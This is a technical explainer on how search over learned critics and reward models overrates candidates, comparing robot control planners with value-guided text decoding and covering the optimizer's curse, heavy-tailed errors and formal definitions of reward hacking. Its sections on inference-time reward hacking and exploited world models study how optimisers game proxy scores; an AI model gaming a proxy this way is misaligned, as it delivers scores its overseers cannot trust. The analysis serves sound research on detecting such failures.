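# How planners exploit learned critics, and what this means for text generation guided by a value function

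## Planners, critics and text generation guided by a value function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which systems learn to choose actions over time to collect as much reward as possible. Many of these systems plan by generating candidate courses of action, scoring each one with models learned from data, and acting on one that scores well. Since about 2021, researchers have built text generators that work similarly, using a language model to propose continuations and a second learned model to score the unfinished text. In both kinds of system, a search for the highest score also finds options that the scoring model overrates, so the score can rise while actual quality stays flat or falls. Researchers in robotics and simulated control encountered this problem first and developed several remedies. Whether those remedies help a text generator depends partly on how closely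 its parts correspond to those of a control system.

### The parts of a control planner

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) set out the standard vocabulary in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An agent in some *state* takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and arrives in a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. A *value function* gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on, and a *critic* is a value function learned from data. A *dynamics model* is a learned predictor of the next state from the current state and an action. A *planner* is any procedure that proposes candidates, scores them, and either keeps the best or samples in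 proportion to the scores.

Model predictive control is a planner of this kind that makes a new plan at every time step. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a version for simulated robots, tested on 104 tasks. At each step, the planner draws 512 sequences of three actions. A small policy network, trained to propose good actions, supplies 24 of them, and the rest are sampled from bell curves over the possible motor commands. The dynamics model predicts the states and rewards for each sequence. The planner then scores the sequences, shifts the bell curves towards the 64 best, and draws again. In most tasks it does six rounds of this. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, observes its new state, and plans again.

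For a sequence of three actions the score is

score = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ V(s₃)

where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards and V(s₃) is the critic's value for the last predicted state. With γ = 0.99, predicted rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and a final value of 10, the score is 1 + 0 + 1.96 + 9.70 = 12.66. Most of that comes from the critic, and this is typical of short plans. In a task that pays the same reward at every step for ever, the critic's term makes up 97% of the score at this discount. Without it the planner would be blind to everything beyond the third action, which is why Hansen and colleagues added it. The layout is still current: in *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), which presents a newer robot controller, a learned model again predicts the states and a critic again scores the last of them.

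### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the terms above, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also allows the action to be a block of tokens. *From r to Q* (2024) formally defines the new state as the old state with the action appended, so the transition is known exactly. A planner therefore doesn't need a learned dynamics model, and errors in predicting states can't build up over a long plan.

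Rewards also differ between control and text generation. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes the usual set-up for text, with no discounting and a reward of zero at every token except the last, when a checker or a learned model scores the finished response. Under these settings, the predicted rewards in the planner's score sum to zero, leaving only the critic's value for the partial text. A decoder that scores unfinished text therefore relies entirely on the critic, whereas a control planner with an accurate reward predictor has at least a few steps of evidence that do not depend on the critic.

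The learned parts are therefore the critic, the reward model if there is one, and the base model π_ref, which proposes the text. The base model can also fail, by never proposing a good continuation, but it cannot give bad text too high a score.

Transitions are exact only while the model writes all the text. A search engine or a code interpreter may return something the model could not foresee, so *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) limits the claim to tools that add no randomness. *KARL* (2026) still uses a value function to guide an agent that writes search queries, summaries and answers. At each of these steps, the system draws several candidates and keeps the one to which its critic, built on a model of only 4 billion parameters, assigns the highest chance of final success.

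### The decoding rule

A decoder could simply take whichever token leads to the highest estimated value. The more common theoretical starting point is gentler, and draws each next token with probability proportional to the base model's probability times the value of the text with that token appended:

p(token) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far) × V(text so far + token)

Suppose that the base model offers three tokens.

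| Token | Base probability | Estimated value | Product | Guided probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The products sum to 0.36, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Token B becomes the most likely, and A remains more likely than C despite its low value. A decoder that maximises the critic alone always picks C. If the values are correct and the base model writes the rest, that is the better choice for this one token, because C leads to success with probability 0.9, compared with an average of 0.5 under the rule. If C's true value is 0.1, the maximiser succeeds with probability 0.1 and the rule with probability 0.30.

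When the reward is simply success or failure and the values are the base model's true chances of success, the guided probabilities are, by Bayes' rule, the base model's probabilities given that the response will succeed. Applying the guidance rule at every token produces the same distribution as drawing complete responses and discarding the failures, usually with much less computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy language of three equally likely letters in which a string fails if it contains a "c". About one in 3,325 strings of 20 letters passes. A generator with the exact value function can reject each "c" as it appears, so it draws only about 30 letters in all.

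Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, brought this form of the rule to neural text generation. Their critic was a lightweight classifier that read an unfinished text and predicted whether the *finished* text would have some attribute, such as formality. They trained it on labelled texts, giving every prefix the label of the whole text. At each step the classifier rescored only the base model's 200 most likely tokens, to save computing time. In one test the system had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line in the right metre that rhymed and ended a sentence. The base model, GPT-2 Medium, never succeeded, while a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time and the guided model 44%. The guided model's English was somewhat worse, as measured by an automatic grammar score, which fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

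Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, describe the method in terms of reinforcement learning. Their critic, which they call a prefix scorer, estimates the reward the base model would receive for finishing the text. The decoder multiplies by exp(λV) instead of V, so rewards need not be probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. At λ = 0 the critic has no effect. In the three-token example, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.34 and 0.17, while λ = 10 gives token C a probability of 0.94, which is almost the same as maximising V. Mudgal and colleagues also tried a blockwise variant, which samples several short continuations and keeps the one with the highest score.

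### Value under which continuation?

A value always depends on the policy followed for the rest of the episode, and with text there are several possible policies. The critics in FUDGE and controlled decoding predict what happens if the base model completes the text without guidance, but in practice the critic will keep guiding the model as it writes the rest.

Zhou and colleagues show the consequences with a small tree. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the base model finds a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise gets nothing. The base model's values are therefore 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, although the best achievable reward on the right is 1. A decoder that maximises the base model's value goes left and gets 0.1, even though its critic is exact. Sampling by the product rule does better. If the base model is equally likely to go either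 way, the rule goes right a third of the time, always finds the reward of 1 there, and averages a reward of 0.4. Rohatgi and colleagues make the same general point, that methods built to maximise reward can get less of it than methods built to sample, even when the values are exact.

The obvious alternative is the value of continuing optimally, but for text this is a poor guide. After almost any mistake a perfect writer could retract it and give the right answer, so almost every prefix would have the highest possible value. Zhou and colleagues use a compromise: the best achievable reward minus a penalty for departing from the base model. The penalty is η times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because text transitions are deterministic, this value has a simple form,

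V = η ln E[exp(reward / η)]

where E is the average over the base model's completions. A large η brings it close to the plain average, and a small η brings it close to the best reward within reach. At η = 0.1 the right branch of the tree is worth 0.70 and the left still 0.10, so the decoder now prefers the right.

The choice of value matters less when every answer is either right or wrong. Both kinds of value then rise with the base model's chance of success, so they rank the continuations in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the better ones. At η = 0.1 the regularised value reproduces the guided probabilities in the table above almost exactly, whereas controlled decoding at the equivalent setting, λ = 10, puts nearly all the probability on token C. Zhou and colleagues' results on competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B fit this pattern. Accuracy was 43.9% for the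 base model, 45.3% with controlled decoding and 46.7% with their own method. Controlled decoding moved about three times as far from the base model as their method did (a KL divergence of 26.8 against 8.7). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value, because their method also used a different training loss and gathered further training text with the guided model.

### Critics and other learned scorers

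Several kinds of learned scorer can steer a decoder. A *reward model* scores a finished response. A *critic* predicts from an unfinished response how much reward is still to come. A *process reward model* scores whether each step of a solution is correct, regardless of what follows. Suppose a model makes a sign error in the second line of a proof but corrects it in seven out of ten continuations. A good process reward model gives that line a score near 0, while a good critic gives it 0.7. If a line is correct but leads into a hopeless approach, the process reward model scores it high and the critic scores it low.

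An *outcome value model* is a critic that learns from final answers alone. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) explain why this works in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. They sample many solutions per problem, mark each 1 or 0 by its final answer, and train the model to predict that mark from every prefix. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average mark of the solutions that share the prefix. If 30 out of 100 of them end correctly, the ideal output is 0.3, which is the base model's chance of success from that prefix. In practice, long prefixes seldom occur twice, so the value model has to generalise from similar ones, and its estimates can be wrong.

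Process reward models are often trained much like critics. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers instead run several completions from each step and count how many reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, the fraction of completions that succeed, from a hard label, which is 1 if any of them succeeds. With one success in eight completions, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1, but neither measures whether the step itself is correct.

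Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared training on labels from completions with training on human labels. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, a model trained on 860,000 examples with labels from completions scored 40.1 out of 100, while a model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5. The model trained on completions was slightly better at picking the best of eight complete answers (65.9% against 64.9% accuracy). So a scorer trained on completions is mostly a critic, even if its developers call it a process reward model.

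### Searching over several continuations

Token reweighting extends a single continuation, whereas Yu and colleagues used their critic for step-level beam search, where a step is roughly one line of a solution. The generator writes K candidate steps, the critic scores the resulting partial solutions, and the search keeps the best b. The generator then writes K/b new candidate steps for each. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of the problems with greedy decoding. A majority vote over 100 samples raised this only to 11.7%, but beam search with 20 candidates per step raised it to 78.7%. *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) later used the same search, noting that it takes less computation than a full tree search.

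Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, did run a tree search, with a critic that developers normally discard. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for tuning language models to human preferences, trains a critic alongside the language model. That critic estimates the return if the *tuned* model finishes the text, including a penalty for drifting from the original model. The resulting decoder, PPO-MCTS, builds a tree of possible continuations before it commits to each token. One round of the search has four stages:

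1. Starting from the present text, follow the branches with the best combination of estimated value, probability under the tuned model and few previous visits, until the search reaches an unexplored node.
2. Add that node's likeliest next tokens as new branches.
3. Score the node with the critic, or with the actual reward if the text is complete.
4. Pass the score back up the tree, updating the averages and visit counts on the way.

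After a fixed number of rounds, the decoder chooses a token based on how often the search visited it, then searches again. Of the early methods, this is the closest to model predictive control, since it looks several actions ahead and commits to one. On a task of continuing negative prompts in a positive tone, the search raised the success rate by 34 percentage points over plain sampling from the same tuned model. Using the same critic to choose among 50 complete samples gave little or no gain. Human judges also preferred the search's output, by about 20 points, which matters because an automatic classifier can be fooled. For general chatbot replies, the human win rate rose by only 5 points.

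These methods date from 2021 to 2023, and their base models were small by present standards. The approach has since been applied to long mathematical reasoning and to safety. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores blocks of thousands of tokens in mathematical reasoning. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), the critic estimates the probability that the base model's finished response will be safe. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, lists guided decoding as one of three main current families. The table compares the parts of a value-guided decoder with those of TD-MPC2.

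| Part | Control planner | Value-guided decoder |
|---|---|---|
| State | Encoded observation of the robot and its surroundings | Prompt plus text so far |
| Action | Motor command | Next token, block or step |
| Transition | Learned dynamics model, with errors | Appending text, exact unless a tool adds randomness |
| Source of proposals | Bell curves over actions, plus a policy network | Base model |
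| Reward | Learned prediction at every step | Usually zero until the end, then a checker or reward model |
| Critic's input | Last predicted state | Partial text |
| Score of an unfinished candidate | Discounted predicted rewards plus the critic's value | Critic's value, alone or combined with the base probability |
| Commitment before the next search | First action of the plan | A token, block or step |

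## Why search finds the critic's mistakes

A critic can be right on average and still overrate the candidate that the planner picks. A score may be high because the candidate is good or because the critic has overrated it, and picking the highest score favours both. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero, the recommended project will on average be worth less than estimated.

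*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof for scores with unbiased errors. The winner's score is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's score. That error averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more. The proof holds for any shape of error distribution.

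### How large the overestimate is

Suppose that n options all have a true value of 0, and that each score adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's score is then entirely error, because it is the largest of n draws of noise. Smith and Winkler put its average at 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives 1.77 for 16 options and 2.51 for 100. The average grows slowly with n and never exceeds √(2 ln n).

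A trained critic normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on any given text is fixed rather than random. The randomness comes from which texts the base model generates, and a larger sample is more likely to include one that the critic scores much too high.

Equally good options are the worst case, because there is no better option for the search to find. In the next case, the true values vary too, also normally and with a standard deviation of 1.

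| Options (n) | Overestimate if all are equally good | Winner's average score if true values vary | Winner's average true value if true values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The scores now have a variance of 2, half from quality and half from noise, so an option's true value is on average half its score. Best-of-16 has an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25, whereas a perfect scorer would have reached 1.77 with the same 16 options. As the number of options grows, the average gap between the chosen option's score and its true value widens, but its average true value also rises. Independent normal noise therefore makes the score overestimate the chosen option's value on average, but it gives no reason to search less.

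Clear differences between the options also reduce the overestimate. With three options spaced one noise standard deviation apart, it falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the planner picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the overestimate is 0.07. Smith and Winkler issued these figures in a 2007 correction, after a simulation error had made the overestimate look much smaller (0.22 at a spacing of one).

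Errors matter less when all the candidates share them. If a critic overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the search has nothing to exploit. Continuations of the same partial text probably share much of the critic's error, which should leave less to exploit, but their true values are also likely to be closer together.

To correct for this, Smith and Winkler pull each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example with varying true values, halving every score makes the scores right on average, but the same option still wins because all the scores shrink by the same proportion. Shrinking can change the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. An option with a score of 2.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1 has an expected value of 1.25, while one with a score of 2.0 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected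 value of 1.6, so the planner should prefer the second. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. A planner would need to know how noisy the critic is on each candidate.

### Which errors make the true value fall

True quality can fall as the search optimizes more strongly if the critic's errors have heavy tails or depend on how good the candidate is.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Under a normal distribution, a value above 6 standard deviations is about a million times rarer than one above 3, but under a power law with exponent 3, doubling the threshold makes a value only eight times rarer. If the critic's errors are normal, a very high score most likely comes from a good candidate and an error in its favor, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an ordinary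 candidate and one enormous error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about a proxy score equal to the true value plus an independent error. Suppose a system accepts only responses that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of the accepted responses approaches the average for unselected responses. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted responses rises without limit.

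Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns language models tuned to a reward model with a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy raises the combined probability of all responses that score above some large t to c/t. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, one response in a thousand scores above 10,000, which adds about 10 to the average. The other 999 are as before, so the true quality is about that of the base model. As t grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Limiting divergence from the base model therefore does not protect against every kind of error.

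Best-of-n cannot go to quite this extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of reward distributions, its proxy score grows no faster than a power of log n. But a slowly growing proxy score doesn't guarantee a good winner. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens to the winner's true reward when that reward has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it:

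- With normal errors, the true reward keeps rising towards the best possible.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it rises to a plateau below the best possible.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of a randomly chosen response, even if it rose at first.

The return can take many samples. Gui and colleagues simulated errors with a Student's t distribution, whose tails get lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward had started to fall by n = 512. With 30, it was still rising, although in theory it must eventually fall. A test with few samples is therefore weak evidence about a search with many. If the critic is badly wrong about only the top 0.1% of responses, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

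Errors that depend on a response's quality can do more damage, even with normal tails. In the same set of simulations, Gui and colleagues made the normal errors larger for worse responses, and best-of-n did worse than choosing at random. The scorer had a rank accuracy of 0.83 in one of the failing cases, so good overall ranking does not prevent this failure. The highest scores come from the group of responses whose scores are most spread out, which here was the bad responses.

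*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates where the turn comes when every answer is either correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w, all normally distributed. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

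n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the scores of correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, n* is about 7. Lowering the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.25 raises n* to about 3,000. A modest difference in spread can therefore determine whether a developer notices the problem.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced this failure in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. As n grew, the true reward of the selected response first rose and then collapsed. Gui and colleagues proved that the true reward can change direction as many times as the curve relating true quality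 to score rank, but no more. For example, if a critic is wrong about responses at the 99.9th percentile but right again above it, the true reward can fall and then rise again. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the true reward can change direction only once, which would let a developer safely stop at the peak, is therefore too strong.

We know less about how common such errors are in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that scores for text from a real language model were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. True quality had still fallen under optimisation in earlier experiments, and they suspect this is because error and quality are not independent. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on public sets of 32 responses per prompt. Downturns were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is reassuring about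 best-of-32, but a decoder that compares 20 candidates at every step of a long solution searches much harder.

In these experiments, the clearest failure in mathematics came from changing the reward model's input. When one reward model received the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by six percentage points by n = 256. When the input kept its usual layout but the question was masked, the fall was no longer significant. The unfamiliar format seems to have done more harm than the missing information.

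Many text critics output a probability between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a proxy with an upper limit cannot produce their catastrophic case. But the limit does little to protect best-of-n, which picks the winner only by the order of the scores. Compressing the scores into a fixed range preserves that order, so if heavy-tailed errors ranked the wrong text first, it still ranks first. The limit helps more when a decoder multiplies the base model's probability by the critic's value, because no error can then raise the product above the base probability.

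### Overestimates that feed back into training

So far the critic has been fixed and the bias has arisen when the planner uses it. In some training methods the critic also learns from its own highest estimates. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves the old estimate towards

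r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. That maximum is a winner's score and is too high for the reasons above. The inflated value becomes the training target for the state before, whose own maximum then helps to set the target for the one before that.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) calculated the size of this bias in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. If n actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. Each update passes on γc of this error, where γ is the discount factor. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. If the error recurs at every step of a long path, the total approaches γc/(1 − γ), which is 0.6 at γ = 0.9 and 6.6 at γ = 0.99. For comparison, the only reward in their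 analysis is 1, for reaching a goal.

The bias also distorts the ranking of actions. States nearer the goal should have higher values, but if γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), or 0.94 in this example, the accumulated bias outweighs the discount and states further away look better. Thrun and Schwartz tested this prediction on a simulated robot with five actions. With the learning method that worked best, the robot failed completely to learn when γ was 0.98 or above. One of the weaker networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although no true value could exceed 1. They calculated that learning a 60-step path with five actions requires errors below about 0.009.

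Many text critics avoid this loop. FUDGE and the outcome value model of Yu and colleagues learn from the results of finished texts, so their training never takes a maximum over their own estimates. Thrun and Schwartz similarly recommended relying more on observed rewards and less on estimates. A critic that did learn from its own maximised estimates, token by token, could build up a large bias, because text generation usually has no discounting to limit it. In the worst case, where several tokens are equally good at every step, a bias of 0.001 per token would add up over 1,000 tokens to 1, the entire range of a success probability. Where one token is clearly best, the bias nearly vanishes. Training on real outcomes removes this feedback, but the decoder still selects for any errors that remain in the finished critic.

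### Reward hacking and model exploitation

The statistical account treats errors as random. A second line of work concerns whether a proxy can ever rank two policies in the opposite order from the truth. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking this way, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to errors in a dynamics model. J(π) denotes the expected return of policy π, with a subscript for the reward function or transition model used to calculate it.

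| | Reward hacking | Model exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What differs | Reward functions R and R′ | Transition models T and T′ |
| What stays the same | The transitions | The reward function |
| Condition, for some policies π and π′ | J_R(π) > J_R(π′) but J_R′(π′) > J_R′(π) | J_T(π) > J_T(π′) but J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π) |
| Large policy sets | Always possible, apart from degenerate cases | Always possible, apart from degenerate cases |
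| Finite policy sets | A safe, non-trivial proxy exists under mild conditions | No such guarantee |

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among plans that definitely clean or definitely skip each room, but it can occur when plans are randomised. For example, the robot's reward is 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0.9 for always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 90% of the time, while the owner values these plans at 1 and 1.9.

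Randomised policies make the general result strong. A policy set counts as large if it contains some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Bhamidipaty and colleagues proved that on such a set any two transition models are exploitable, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them makes all policies equally good. If some small change to the probabilities raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after that change meet the definition of exploitability. Models avoid this only if they agree everywhere on the direction of improvement, in which case they rank all policies identically. The proof also recovers the corresponding theorem of Skalse and colleagues for rewards. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because the set of those policies is also large.

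Exploitation is therefore essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, but this only means that a reversal exists somewhere. It may be tiny, and the planner may never come across it. So Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version of exploitation that ignores small reversals, and use it to derive a planning horizon that is safe for a given model error.

They also show that every case of exploitation can be rewritten as a reward hack. If the wrong transition model reverses the order of two policies, we can keep the true transitions and construct a reward that is positive for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one and negative for whatever it does less often. The constructed reward ranks the worse policy higher, while the original reward ranks the better one higher. But not every reward hack can be rewritten as a case of exploitation. For example, one reward could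 be given for pressing the left button and another for pressing the right, wherever the buttons lead. These rewards give opposite rankings of a policy that always presses left and one that always presses right. An error about where the buttons lead couldn't cause that reversal, because neither reward depends on it.

A planner cannot exploit an exact transition model, and text generation has one except where the planner has to predict a tool's output. Outside that case, text generators avoid model exploitation in the strict sense, which is one source of reversals in control planning. The critic and the reward model can still cause reversals, and reward hacking can occur even when the transition model is exact. The impossibility result for rewards still applies because a language model can vary its token probabilities continuously.

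Other definitions of hacking require the true reward to fall. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and count it as hacking if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. Khalaf and colleagues count it as hacking if, beyond some n, the true reward falls while the proxy score keeps rising. Independent normal noise meets neither definition. Heavy-tailed errors that bring the true reward of best-of-n back down to the average for a random response meet Khalaf and colleagues' definition but not Laidlaw and colleagues'. Errors that are largest for bad responses can meet both. Khalaf and colleagues' definition is the most useful for setting n, while Laidlaw and colleagues' is useful for judging whether guidance was worth using.

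### Estimation error and wrong targets

A critic's total error has two parts:

score − true quality = (score − target) + (target − true quality)

A critic's target is the quantity it is trained to predict, such as the base model's chance of reaching a correct final answer. The first part of the critic's error is estimation error, which more data can reduce. Suppose 16 partial solutions each have a true success rate of 0.3, and a developer estimates each rate from 100 completions. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.046, so the highest of the 16 is too high by about 0.08 on average. With 400 completions each, the excess halves to 0.04.

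The second part of the error comes from training the critic on the wrong target, and no amount of data reduces it. Suppose one partial solution relies on guessing and reaches the correct answer half the time, while another reasons soundly and reaches it 40% of the time. A critic that predicts final-answer accuracy should score the guess higher, and more training data will only make it do so more reliably. If the developer wanted sound reasoning, final-answer accuracy was the wrong measure of success. A critic can also have the wrong target because it predicts the wrong continuation, as in Zhou and colleagues' small tree.

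Even estimation error can persist after adding more data of the same kind. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a model predicts the effects of treatments with a small average error. The data come from randomly assigned treatments, and the analyst keeps separate data for evaluation. The treatment that the model ranks highest nevertheless has no effect, because the model has the wrong form and its error is concentrated where data are sparse. Choosing the top-ranked treatment selects for this error, which the small average doesn't reveal. A neural critic is more flexible than such a model, but it also trains mostly on the kind of text the base model usually generates, and an intensive search reaches other kinds of text.

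A developer can tell the two parts apart by sampling many completions of each partial text the search selected, using the policy whose results the critic is supposed to predict, and scoring them with the training reward. If the critic predicted 0.8 and only half of the completions succeed, the problem is estimation error. If 80% succeed but careful readers dislike the results, the critic is accurate and the problem is the training reward.

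## Testing for exploitation in model-based reinforcement learning

In games and robot simulations, researchers can execute a plan and record its return, so they can measure exploitation fairly directly. They mainly look at the gap between the predicted and actual return, and at how performance changes when they turn search on.

### Predicted and obtained return

For a single plan,

gap = predicted return − obtained return

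and a positive gap means that the learned models were too optimistic. Ha and Schmidhuber gave the best-known example in *World Models* (2018). They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. From 10,000 games of random play, they trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the player dies. The second network could then stand in for the game. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a small controller that survived as long as possible in this learned game, and only the finished controller played the real one.

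In early trials, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks don't work in the real game. To make them harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of each predicted frame.

| Temperature | Score in learned game | Score in real game | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
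| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect predicted scores were no better than random. The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, where the learned game was harder than the real one. At 1.30 the gap between predicted and real scores almost disappeared, but the real score was 339 steps lower. A small gap shows that the predictions were about right on average, but the controller may still perform poorly.

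A large gap between scores in the learned game and the real one is not always due to exploitation. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the player did. Any controller would have scored close to the maximum there, so the search had no particular weakness to find. The early trick, in contrast, depended on movements that the search had discovered. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know the gap for behaviour that no search selected, such as random play, but Ha and Schmidhuber reported random play only in the real game. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, "model exploitation" became a set phrase only after their work.

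*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) shows why a baseline matters by comparing a gradient-based planner, which might be especially good at finding model errors, with planners that sample candidate plans. For ten-step plans, every planner's predicted return was 2.05 to 2.19 too high. Some overestimation was expected because the critic was trained to estimate above the average return. The gaps were nearly equal, so they gave no sign that the gradient-based planner exploited the model more than the others did.

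Another baseline comes from running the same planner on the true simulator. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained dynamics models of five simulated systems from recorded episodes. They tuned a planner on the simulator, then ran it with the same settings on each learned model. The predicted reward rarely exceeded the obtained reward when the planner used the simulator, but it often did when the planner used a learned model. For a humanoid robot, the learned model's prediction was too high at nearly every time step. The planner had no critic, so the excess could not have come from one.

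The errors were visible in the plans. In a task where a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model could predict collisions between ball and cup for ordinary action sequences, but the search found sequences for which the model predicted no collision. In the humanoid's plans, the robot floated in midair, although in that task the model's predictions for ordinary action sequences were visibly wrong too.

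Average accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to errors that appear only under search. Lutter and colleagues found that training a model on longer predictions kept reducing its mean squared error, but beyond a certain length the planner earned less reward with it. In the ball-and-cup task, the planner earned a high reward only with models that used coarse time steps, although their error was about ten times that of models with finer steps. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviewed physical robots that plan with learned video predictions, and reported that they performed inconsistently because their planners exploited errors in the model and reward function.

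### Performance with and without search

Chang and colleagues used the second measure to study why search helps some algorithms and harms others. They chose two algorithms with similar networks and training losses, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 chooses actions by searching with the three-step planner described earlier. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state, but only to give its networks a better representation of states, and it chooses actions directly with a policy network. Chang and colleagues gave MR.Q the same planner and compared each algorithm's performance with and without it on 17 simulated tasks, 12 from the DeepMind Control Suite and 5 from Gym, two standard collections.

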